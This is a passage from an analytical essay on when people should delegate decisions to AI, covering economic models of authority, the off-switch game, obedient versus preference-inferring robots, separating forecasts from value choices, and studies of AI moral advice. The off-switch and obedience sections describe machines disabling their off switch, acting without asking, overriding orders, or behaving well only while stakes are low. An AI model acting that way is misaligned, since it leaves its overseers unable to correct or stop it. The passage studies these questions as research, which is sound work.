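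A person can also be right to delegate a whole class of decisions even if she disagrees with some of them. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and a person who thinks rain is 50% likely doesn't know what the ticket will cost. The AI will forecast either 60% or 40%. She believes its forecasts are far too cautious, and that it always rains after a 60% forecast and never rains after a 40% forecast. Whatever the price, she expects to do at least as well by letting the AI decide as by deciding without its forecast. At 50 cents, for example, she expects the AI to buy only when it is going to rain and gain 25 cents on average, while she would expect to break even on her own. But at 90 cents the AI always refuses, even when its forecast is 60% and she would be certain of winning. She would do best to see the forecast and decide for herself, in line with the value of information. This assumes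 that she is right about the AI's caution, and many of the reviewers in the experiments were wrong about when to disagree with an AI.

### Reach changes which decisions arise

The studies of reviewers gave the person and the AI the same cases, but outside a study an AI may meet cases that the person never would. In a third example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and goals. Alice faces one of three equally likely boxes. The first is worth 2 on average, the second is worth nothing, and the third would lose money, so she leaves it shut. Her average is 0.67. Bob may also come across two better boxes, worth 2.5 and 5, and if all five are equally likely, his average is 1.9. Alice should delegate to Bob as long as he charges her less than about 1.23.

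Alice gains by delegating even to an agent that is trying to harm her if its reach is great enough that its worst option is better for her than the best of her own. But greater reach can also make delegation worse for her. Suppose Bob now has goals of his own and may also come across a sixth box that he wants to open even though doing so harms Alice. If she loses more than 5.5 when he opens it, she is better off with her own three boxes.

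Herrmann and colleagues write that an AI might have options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation, and might bring about new situations, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. An AI's good record on decisions people used to make is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle new ones. One response is to limit what the AI can see or do. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models a treatment decision influenced by an AI that may or may not be aligned, and finds that giving the AI coarser information reduces its influence on the decision. That protects against a hostile AI, but it may also prevent a friendly one from helping.

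Another response is to try delegating and watch the results. In an extended version of the paper under the same title, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) simulated a person who repeatedly chooses between deciding and delegating. She picks whichever has had better outcomes so far, with a bonus for the option she has tried less often. In preliminary simulations her choices converged on the better option, provided that the value of the outcomes did not vary too much. The researchers recommend this method only for low-stakes or repeatable decisions, because after a catastrophe it is too late to apply what she has learned. The method also assumes that the AI behaves the same way throughout, so a record of small decisions would be misleading if the AI behaved well only while the stakes were low.

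### What economists say about bosses and subordinates

Economists have studied the same problem in companies. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss may have the formal authority to reverse anything her subordinate proposes. But if he knows much more than she does and their goals are not too far apart, he has the real authority, because she will approve his proposals for fear of choosing something worse.

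Approving everything can be a sensible choice as well as a symptom of automation bias. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate. An official who has to approve fifty AI decisions an hour faces both, so the AI has most of the real authority even if the law gives her the final say.

Giving the subordinate formal authority as well has a benefit and a cost. He works harder to find good projects because nobody can overrule him, but the boss loses control over which one he chooses. Suppose her favourite project is worth 100 to her and his favourite is worth 60 to her on average. She has a 20% chance of finding out what the projects are worth, and he has a 50% chance. If she keeps the authority, she picks her favourite when she is informed and otherwise approves his proposal if he has one, which is worth

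0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 60 = 44

If she gives up the authority and this motivates him to raise his chance of being informed to 90%, he picks his favourite whenever he is informed and otherwise relies on her, which is worth

0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 56

This argument for delegation is weaker for an AI, which probably doesn't need authority to motivate it. If the AI is informed 90% of the time whether or not it has authority, keeping authority is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 60 = 63.2 to the boss, compared with 56 for delegating. These figures leave out the cost of the boss's own research. They also assume that she never makes a mistake once she is informed, which the evidence on overrides does little to support.

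A boss could also ask a better-informed agent for advice and make the decision herself. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that she does better by delegating the decision to the agent, as long as their goals don't differ too much relative to her uncertainty.

In a standard kind of model, delegating to an AI with different goals can work better than asking it for advice. A city needs a repair budget between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. An AI knows the right amount but aims for 10 more. If the mayor delegates, the budget is always 10 too high, for a squared error of 100. If she asks for the exact figure and believes the answer, the AI does best by overstating it by 10. If she subtracts 10, the AI does best by overstating it further. Only a vague report is credible, such as whether the need is above or below 30. The mayor would then choose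 the middle of the reported range, 15 or 65, for an average squared error of about 308. With no advice, she would choose 50, for an average squared error of 833.

She loses less from the difference between their goals than she would from deciding without the AI's information. If the AI instead aimed for a budget 30 too high, delegating would give her a loss of 900, and she would do better to choose 50 herself.

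Dessein also found that keeping a right of veto usually makes the boss worse off unless the conflict is extreme. One likely reason is that an agent expecting a veto will propose what the boss will accept instead of what it knows to be suitable. Requiring a person to approve each AI decision gives that person a veto, so Dessein's result is a serious challenge to this form of oversight. But the agent in his model is well informed and reports strategically, while many reviewers are there to catch honest mistakes. The result also concerns choices along a scale, such as a budget, and may not hold when the only choice is yes or no. Herrmann and colleagues add that the boss in these older models knows how the agent's goals differ from hers, which is unrealistic for AI.

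### The off-switch game

A person's right to stop an AI is useful only if the AI doesn't prevent her from using it. A machine that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine would do better to leave the switch alone. In the paper's model, the machine's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is.

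The machine moves first. It can act at once, which includes disabling the switch. It can propose the act and wait for the person's decision, or it can switch itself off. If it waits, the person either allows the act or stops it. With U as the value of the act to the person, the results are:

| | Person would allow the act | Person would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine acts at once | U | U |
| Machine asks first | U | 0 |
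| Machine switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the machine estimates a 60% chance that an act is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, she allows the act when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so asking her first has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Asking a person who never makes mistakes can't be worse than acting at once, because she stops the machine only when stopping it is better for her.

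Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the act is good or bad. Asking is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Asking is worth more than 2 only if her error rate, *e*, is below 0.4. At an error rate of 20%, asking is worth 4, so the machine should ask. At 50%, her answer is no better than chance and asking is worth 1, so the machine should act without asking.

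Asking is better only if the person's error rate, *e*, is below the probability that the act is bad, which was 0.4 in this example. If the machine is 95% sure that the act is good, the person must err less than 5% of the time. This is the same break-even calculation, with a catch rate of 1 − *e* and a wrong-override rate of *e*. A machine that is certain gains nothing by asking, and loses if the person might make a mistake.

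Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult aboard. The car's information about what it should do is fairly good, and the toddler would be a poor judge of whether to stop it, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

Deference therefore depends on the machine being uncertain, and on its uncertainty being justified. Suppose the true probability that the act is good is 60%, but the machine puts it at 99%, and the person errs 10% of the time. By the machine's estimate, acting is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 8.9, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 2 and asking is worth 5. Making every machine very uncertain would not solve this, because a machine that can't tell good acts from bad ones is of little use. The paper finds that usefulness falls more steeply when the machine has more options to choose from.

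The paper's model assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which is more forgiving than assuming a fixed error rate. But the participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment were least likely to adjust the worst estimates, which suggests that the assumption can fail where it matters most. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about beliefs and errors typically unrealistic, and works out the machine's best choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors.

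The original game also has a single round, and asking does not reduce the payoff. If asking reduced the payoff by 1 in the example above, the highest acceptable error rate would fall from 40% to 30%. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to repeated choices in which the AI decides whether to act or ask, and can learn to act alone when that is safe and defer when the risk is high. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) makes asking and overseeing reduce the payoff, and gives both sides private information. In that model, if the AI asks only about doubtful proposals, the person learns from the request that something may be wrong. If it asks about good and doubtful proposals alike, she learns nothing from being asked and may shut down a good one.

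A more basic limit is that the machine in the off-switch game already aims to serve the person and is only unsure what that requires. The game gives no such reason to defer to an AI pursuing some other goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a well-meaning machine, if it had another way to learn what the person wants, might disable the switch, find out, and only then decide whether to act.

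### Obeying orders or inferring what people want

People can give mistaken orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always obeys with one that treats a person's orders as evidence of what she wants and acts on its best estimate. A self-driving car should let its owner take over if she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

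In their model, the person knows her own preferences but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve them. If the robot's model of her is correct, a robot that infers her preferences as well as possible never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better if she makes mistakes. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain, but the longer it takes to learn her preferences, because her orders are poorer evidence of them.

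Whether it is rational for a person to let a robot decide for her depends on the robot's model of what she might care about. Suppose a kitchen robot assumes that she cares only about price and taste. The menu has a cheap, bland dish, an expensive, tasty one, and a third that is exactly halfway between them on both. She orders the third because her guest is allergic to nuts and it is the only dish without them. No weighting of price and taste makes the middle dish better than both of the others, so the robot concludes that she has made a mistake and serves something else.

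In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be but still outperformed the robot that always obeyed. Designers should therefore include too many possible concerns in the model rather than too few.

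A wrong estimate of how often the person makes mistakes is easier to deal with. The theoretically best robot may choose badly if it assumes the wrong error rate, but a simpler robot, which assumes whatever preferences would make her orders most likely, takes the same actions regardless of the error rate it assumes. The simpler robot is also at least as likely to follow her first order as any other robot that infers her preferences.

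Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience. They also tested a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether each one, taken by itself, makes sense under its model. If too many don't, it goes on obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing from its model, and just as well when none were.

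The check works only if the missing concern shows up early. If the guest with the allergy comes to one meal in a hundred, the first ten orders have only about a 10% chance of including such a meal. The robot would probably pass its own check and start deciding for itself whether to obey before the allergy affected an order.

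## Can value choices be separated from reasoning about facts?

A robot that infers its owner's priorities from her orders may get them wrong. It looks safer to have the machine forecast each option's outcomes and have people say how much each outcome matters. This should be easy under expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, because the theory takes two separate inputs, a probability for each possible outcome and a utility (a number for how good that outcome is). It combines them as an expected-loss calculation combines probabilities and losses.

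### One forecast, two decisions

Suppose two hospitals use the same AI, which gives a patient a 20% probability of having a disease. The first hospital counts a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm, so by the threshold formula it treats anyone above 10%. The second counts the two errors as equally bad, so its threshold is 50%. The first hospital treats the patient and the second doesn't, though neither has made a factual error. Records of a million such patients could confirm that 20% of them have the disease, but each hospital would still have to judge how bad each error is to set its threshold.

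The hospitals disagree only about patients whose probability lies between 10% and 50%. If today's AI puts 300 of every 1,000 patients in that range and a better one puts only 50 there, the hospitals will disagree much less often, though neither hospital has changed its values. If every forecast were exactly 0% or 100%, every threshold would lead to the same decisions.

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the split a mathematical foundation in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if she had one set of probabilities and one scale of utilities. In principle, an observer could work out both from her choices. But this assumes that a prize is worth the same to her whatever else happens. Suppose a farmer will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if his harvest fails. He may think failure is 30% likely,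 or he may think it is about 18% likely and value a dollar twice as much in a bad year.

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a system of government that separates value choices from reasoning about facts. His slogan is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and people would bet on which policies will raise it. The betting market would produce estimates of welfare with and without a proposed policy, and the policy would become law if the estimate with it was clearly higher. Hanson told the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy aggregates both values and information, and that he wants to change only how it aggregates information.

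For example, the measure might be income plus leisure, with a price for each hour of leisure. Suppose traders expect a policy to add $1,000 to the average person's yearly income and take away 40 hours of leisure. If the representatives price leisure at $20 an hour, the policy raises the measure by $200 and passes. At $30 an hour, it lowers the measure by $200 and fails. This method doesn't require the traders to agree with the price or the voters to understand the policy.

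Hanson supports the betting half with evidence that markets forecast well, such as markets that consistently beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its own printer sales. This evidence doesn't show that representatives can write down what voters care about. If the policy also makes cities noisier and the measure leaves out noise, the traders have no reason to consider it.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, apply the split between facts and values to AI. They define prediction as using known information to generate new information, such as the probability that a card payment is fraudulent. Judgment means working out how good or bad each action would be in each situation. A bank would need little judgment if it knew for certain whether a payment was genuine. Otherwise, it also has to know how bad each possible mistake would be. If refusing an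 honest customer costs $10 and paying a thief costs $190, the bank should refuse any payment with more than a 5% chance of fraud.

A good prediction can reduce the time people spend on judgment, because nobody has to work out what to do in situations that the AI has ruled out. Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can exercise judgment, since they saw no way at the time for an AI to work out the utilities in people's heads. But prediction and judgment would still be separate if a machine did both, because how likely a disease is and how bad it would be to miss it are different questions.

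The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, divides whole decisions into two kinds instead. He expects AI to outperform people on "fact-based" decisions, such as whether a tumour is cancerous, and people to keep "judgment-based" ones, such as immigration policy. But a diagnosis doesn't settle whether to operate, which also depends on how the patient weighs a longer life against months of recovery. Immigration policy, in turn, depends partly on forecasts about jobs and housing. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that self-driving cars might kill fewer people than human drivers do, but that society might still find those deaths less acceptable. Most decisions need both facts and value judgments, so assigning each one entirely to AI or to people would give AI some value choices and leave people with some forecasts that they make badly.

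### Can a forecaster stay neutral?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't leave values to others, because accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of their job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. She should want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

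Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. His example was a batch of polio vaccine with a 99.9% probability of being free of live virus. A doctor who inoculates children might require 99.99%, while a vet who inoculates pet monkeys might be content with 99%. Declaring the vaccine safe would mislead the doctor, and declaring it unsafe would mislead the vet. Always using the strictest standard would be wrong for everybody with a less strict one. The scientist should report 99.9% and let the doctor and the vet each decide.

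Rudner had already considered this suggestion and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99.9% is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 99.9%, so she still has to decide whether her evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. He also admitted that his account doesn't resemble ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a probability.

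For a single decision, Jeffrey seems to be right. Suppose an analyst thinks a patient's risk is either 5% or 35%, and that the two are equally likely. The expected loss depends only on the average, 20%, so each hospital can decide as if the risk were known to be 20%, and the analyst doesn't have to accept either figure.

Values matter again when she decides whether to look for more evidence. The first hospital would treat the patient at 35% but not at 5%, so it might gain from another test. The second would not treat the patient at either figure, so it has no reason to find out which is right. How much evidence is enough therefore depends on how bad a mistake would be, as Rudner said, even if nobody accepts a hypothesis.

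Forecasters also have to present their results in some form. Partly for this reason, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for people who advise policymakers in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*. An AI that reports only "low", "medium" or "high" risk raises the same problem. If "low" means anything under 15%, the first hospital can't distinguish a patient at 12%, whom it would want to treat, from one at 3%. By choosing 15%, the designers have made part of the hospital's value choice for it, even if they thought they were only deciding how to present the results. If the AI gives only a recommendation, such as to treat a patient or release a defendant, the whole value choice has been made for the people it advises.

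### Values in the evidence

Somebody's values may have shaped the evidence behind even a precise probability. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas gives the example of a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Researchers gave three groups of rats different doses, kept a fourth group as a control, and examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, other experts re-examined the slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. In one re-examination, seven pathologists settled their disagreements by majority vote.

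If a pathologist classifies every borderline slide as cancer, dioxin looks more dangerous, which may lead to unnecessary regulation. Classifying none of them as cancer makes it look safer, which may harm public health. Douglas reports that an industry-sponsored re-examination made dioxin look less potent and helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

An AI that learns from such slides will also learn how the pathologists treated the doubtful ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 slides clearly show cancer and another 100 are borderline, half of which really are cancer. The true rate is 10%. If cautious pathologists label all the borderline slides as cancer, the AI learns a rate of 15%. If relaxed ones label none of them as cancer, it learns 5%. A regulator who takes the 15% as a neutral estimate and then adds a safety margin is counting caution twice, much as the doctor counted one scan as two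 pieces of evidence.

The pathologists could instead record their doubts. If they gave each borderline slide a 50% probability of being cancer, the AI would learn the correct rate. Douglas objects that scientists often can't estimate their uncertainty so precisely. For instance, epidemiologists rely on death certificates for causes of death, but the certificates are particularly unreliable for soft-tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer, and nobody knows how often they are wrong. She also repeats Rudner's argument that somebody has to decide whether the estimate of uncertainty is good enough.

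Douglas argues that facts and values become mixed when evidence is produced, and that pretending otherwise makes the value judgments harder to discuss. She doesn't conclude that they are the same thing. A regulator's wish to protect the public, for example, is not evidence that dioxin causes cancer.

Her argument is weakest when people can compare the forecasts with an outcome that doesn't depend on the labellers' judgment. If an AI gives a group of patients a 15% risk of dying within a year and 10% of them die, the hospital can see that the forecasts are too high and adjust them, whatever caused the error. No similar outcome settles how to classify the borderline rat livers, and asking more pathologists only produces more opinions about the same slides.

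### Choosing what to predict

Checking forecasts against outcomes doesn't help if somebody has chosen the wrong outcome to predict. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that identified patients for extra care. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* explains that the ideal target for such algorithms is patients' future health needs, but they often predict future costs instead. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients because they had less access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower scores.

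The algorithm did what its designers had asked. It predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*. It would have passed a conventional test, as *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out. Yet Obermeyer and colleagues, cited in *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, estimated that removing the bias would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre and warned that the result may not apply elsewhere, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes. But predicting costs instead of need is an easy mistake to repeat, because hospitals have detailed records of costs and no comparable record of need.

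Choosing the wrong target also distorts any measurement of oversight. Suppose a care programme has one place left. One candidate will cost $10,000 next year. The other is sicker but will cost only $6,000, because he lives two hours from the nearest clinic. The AI predicts both costs correctly and gives the place to the first patient, but a nurse overrides it and gives the place to the second. Her override counts as a mistake if auditors score decisions by cost, but as a caught error if they score them by illness. The auditors can't calculate how many of the AI's errors she catches until someone decides whether the programme should prioritise patients by cost or by illness.

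Replacing cost with "need" still leaves a value choice. The programme could rank patients by how many chronic conditions they have, which favours the sickest; by avoidable costs, which favours those whose care would save the most money; or by how much the programme would help them, which might favour the moderately ill. Solove and Matsumi argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that any scoring system involves value judgments about what matters most, and that such systems tend to favour whatever is easy to measure. Once someone has chosen a target, though, predicting it is largely a factual task.

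### Words that describe and judge

Sometimes nobody can state the target without making a value judgment. The philosopher Hilary Putnam discussed such cases in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). A historian who calls a king cruel both describes and condemns him, and may also use his cruelty to explain why his subjects rebelled.

Putnam thought that "cruel" can't be divided into a factual part, such as "causes great suffering", and a negative judgment, because no neutral description picks out the same acts. Surgeons caused terrible pain before anaesthetics existed, but they weren't usually cruel. Somebody who leads a gifted young person astray to stop her from developing her talent is cruel even if the victim feels no pain. To know which acts the word covers, one has to understand what is wrong with them. Putnam still accepted that distinguishing facts from values is useful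 for some purposes, but he denied that every statement can be classed as one or the other.

Many AI systems classify things with words like "abusive". Two moderators may agree about what a comment says, who wrote it and how the recipient reacted, and still disagree about whether it is abusive. An AI that gives the comment an 80% probability of being abusive may only be predicting that 80% of moderators would call it that. This prediction can be checked, but even if it is accurate, it doesn't show that the majority is right.

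An organisation can choose a narrower target that people with different values could check in the same way. A child protection agency could ask for the probability that a child will go to hospital with an injury within a year, rather than the probability that the parents are cruel. That forecast is factual, but it leaves out a child whose parents humiliate her every day without physically hurting her. Somebody still has to decide how much such harm matters and look for it by other means.

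### Where the division of work holds

People can safely leave the forecast to an AI and make the value choice themselves when three conditions hold. First, they have chosen the outcome to forecast beforehand and understand what it leaves out. Second, the record of whether that outcome happened doesn't depend on the recorder's opinion. Third, the AI reports a probability that somebody has checked against real results, not just a label or a recommendation.

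Detecting card fraud and predicting whether a patient will die within a year both come close to meeting these conditions. Bail is a harder case. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest. Missed court dates are easy to record, but arrests are an imperfect measure of crime because they depend partly on where the police patrol. Choosing patients for extra care meets the conditions only once someone has defined "need". Judgments about cruelty or abuse meet them only in part.

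Even when all three conditions hold, a reviewer can mix the two inputs again. With two options, the threshold formula is equivalent to treating a patient whenever

odds of disease × (cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm) > 1

Doubling the odds has the same effect on a decision as doubling how bad a miss is considered relative to a false alarm, so a log of overrides doesn't show which of the two a doctor changed. Suppose a doctor at the second hospital treats a patient to whom the AI gives a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4. If she accepts the 20% but considers a miss more than four times as bad as a false alarm, she is departing from the hospital's policy. But if the override form only has a field for a medical reason, she will probably write that the risk is higher than the AI estimates.

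To check this, the hospital can ask her for a probability each time and compare her answers with the results. If she writes 60% for each of a hundred such patients and only 20 have the disease, she was not correcting the AI's facts. She may have misjudged the risk, or changed a value and recorded it as a fact.

This matters most if the developer retrains the AI on her answers. Raising a probability from 20% to 60% multiplies the odds by six. If the AI learned to raise everyone's odds that much, the first hospital, with its threshold of 10%, would begin treating patients whose true risk is below 2%. One doctor's priorities would have changed the treatment at another hospital, and everyone involved would think the forecasts had improved.

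People make the opposite mistake when they change a value to compensate for a factual error. Suppose the first hospital notices that the AI reports a 5% risk for older patients whose true risk is 10%, so it lowers the treatment threshold for older patients from 10% to 5%. The new threshold implies that a miss is nineteen times as bad as a false alarm for older patients and nine times as bad for everyone else, even though the hospital cares about both groups equally. If the developer later corrects the AI and nobody remembers why the threshold is lower, the hospital will treat older patients whose true risk is only 5%. It would have been better to correct the forecast and leave the threshold alone.

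## Should people keep moral decisions if AI reasons better about them?

Leaving choices about values to people makes sense if people make them well, or if they have a right to make them even when they choose badly. AI systems give moral advice, and in several studies people liked it at least as much as advice from other people, including a professional philosopher.

### What ratings of moral advice can show

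A 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in *The New York Times*. Nine hundred people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. They found the AI's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about as nuanced, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

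In the 2023 study *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice*, online participants, MBA students and a panel of academics and clergy rated advice from GPT-4, an earlier model, as useful as Appiah's. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a pilot study with a similar design, in which the researchers first showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that differences in style wouldn't decide the result.

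Writing style may strongly affect how people judge moral reasoning. In Aharoni and Fernandes (2024), *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, adults who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's moral evaluations higher than people's on almost every measure. But the human evaluations came from undergraduates, and a reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to how the answers were written.

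A biopsy can show whether a highly rated diagnosis was correct. There is no comparable test for moral advice, so a high rating shows only that people find the advice convincing. A panel of slave owners in 1800 would probably have preferred an adviser who recommended treating slaves more kindly to one who told them to free everybody. An adviser with much better moral judgment than the raters could therefore score lower than one who shares their mistakes.

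AI moral advice can also sway people when it is inconsistent. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that ChatGPT gave advice sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one life to save five, depending on the wording of the question. Participants' judgments moved towards whichever advice they received. In *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) found that 230 participants generally preferred the AI's moral judgments but were less likely to agree with a judgment if they believed a machine had written it.

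### How consistent are AI and human judgments?

Researchers can test moral judgment without knowing the right answers by changing something that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the judgment changes. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues gave four language models and 285 Americans the same 13 moral dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Unlike people, the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice.

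The researchers then compared versions of the model Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases, while the version without that training had neither. Companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings of their replies, so the training that makes their advice appealing may also make it less consistent.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, measured the preference for inaction, called omission bias, with pairs of questions. In one pair, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. One question is whether you would tell him to do it. The other is whether you would stop him if he were about to do it. Anyone who answers "no" to both lets the deer suffer in the first case and die quickly in the second. Across 218 hard cases, eight mostly small or older models answered "no" to both questions between 6% and 55% of the time. In each of the three families with two sizes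 of model, the larger one did this less often.

Answering "no" in both cases isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone might think it wrong to interfere in either. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that deciding which biases to remove from a model is itself an ethical choice. But answering "yes" to both "Do you approve of this?" and "Do you oppose this?" is a mistake on any moral view.

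Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, looked for contradictions of this kind in ten recent models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million questions. The format of the question affected every model, though the effects on Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning were small. When the models stated their decisions in their own words, the decisions closely matched numerical ratings they had given separately. So a model can have a fairly stable moral view that a yes-or-no question hides.

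A model may have stable views on single dilemmas without having a stable ranking of values. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty and not causing physical harm. If a model judges unfairness worse than disloyalty and disloyalty worse than disobedience, it should also judge unfairness worse than disobedience. In 36 of 60 tests, the models' preferred choices fitted a consistent ranking of this kind. Random choices would fit one in only about 1 in 400 tests, so the models' choices had real structure.

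But reversing the order within each pair changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, the model Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other. Averaging over all the tests hid this problem and made four of the five models seem to have a stable ranking much like most people's. The researchers took each answer before the model had done any reasoning, which may have made the models look less stable than they are in use.

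People are inconsistent too. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When participants read how many people would be saved, 72% preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everybody. When they read how many would die under the same programmes, only 22% preferred the certain option. Training in ethics may not help. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order of moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's.

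On this evidence, rewording a question probably changes people's answers less than most models' answers. The results from Cheung and colleagues support this, and Wasson and colleagues cite research in which people's moral choices fit stable rankings. But consistency doesn't make a judgment right, since a committed racist can be consistent.

Models do better on tests of whether they notice what matters in a case. For the MoReBench benchmark, philosophers wrote checklists of points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Leading models' analyses covered only about 60% to 75% of them. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought this comparison unfair and asked the models to write checklists too. Checklists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points and added many relevant points that the philosophers had left out. However, Mistral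 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 86%. Since it matched the leading models, the test probably measures how many considerations a model can list and is a poor guide to how well it weighs them.

AI systems also disagree with one another. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a test of 100 dilemmas in which Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would break a moral rule, whereas Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas changed from one version to the next, becoming more utilitarian, or more concerned with the total good than with individual rights. An organisation that hands moral decisions to AI therefore has to choose which model's values to rely on, and a software update may change those values.

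### Why people might keep the decisions anyway

There might be other reasons to leave moral decisions to people even if an AI reasoned better. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition the source of information about human values. In their view, if nobody would endorse an action under the best conditions for thinking about it, the action isn't in line with human values, however intelligent the AI that chose it. They accept that people may express their values badly when rushed or poorly informed.

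Under this argument, people have final authority over what they value, but they don't have to make every decision. Many participants in the disease experiment might have changed their minds after seeing both descriptions. An AI that correctly predicted people's considered answers could serve their values better than a quick vote. Somebody would still have to check the predictions by asking some people to think the questions through, and repeat the check as values change. The argument therefore supports regular audits more than human approval of each case. It also concerns only what people value, which can be morally wrong, as the slave owners' values were.

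The philosopher Alison Hills gives a different reason in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Suppose a woman stops eating meat only because a trustworthy friend tells her it is wrong. She may know that it is wrong, but she can't explain why or work out whether she should stop wearing leather. She lacks what Hills calls moral understanding. Hills argues that we need this understanding to do the right thing for the right reasons and to justify ourselves to others, and that we can't get it by taking somebody's word. She concludes that we should think moral questions through even when a more reliable adviser could answer them.

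David Enoch argues in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that other people bear the risk of our moral mistakes. Suppose an official makes 100 decisions, and each mistake wrongs one person. If she is right 70 times and an adviser would be right 85 times, she wrongs 15 more people by relying on her own judgment than by deferring to the adviser. Enoch accepts that she may miss something valuable by deferring, but he thinks protecting others from wrongs matters more.

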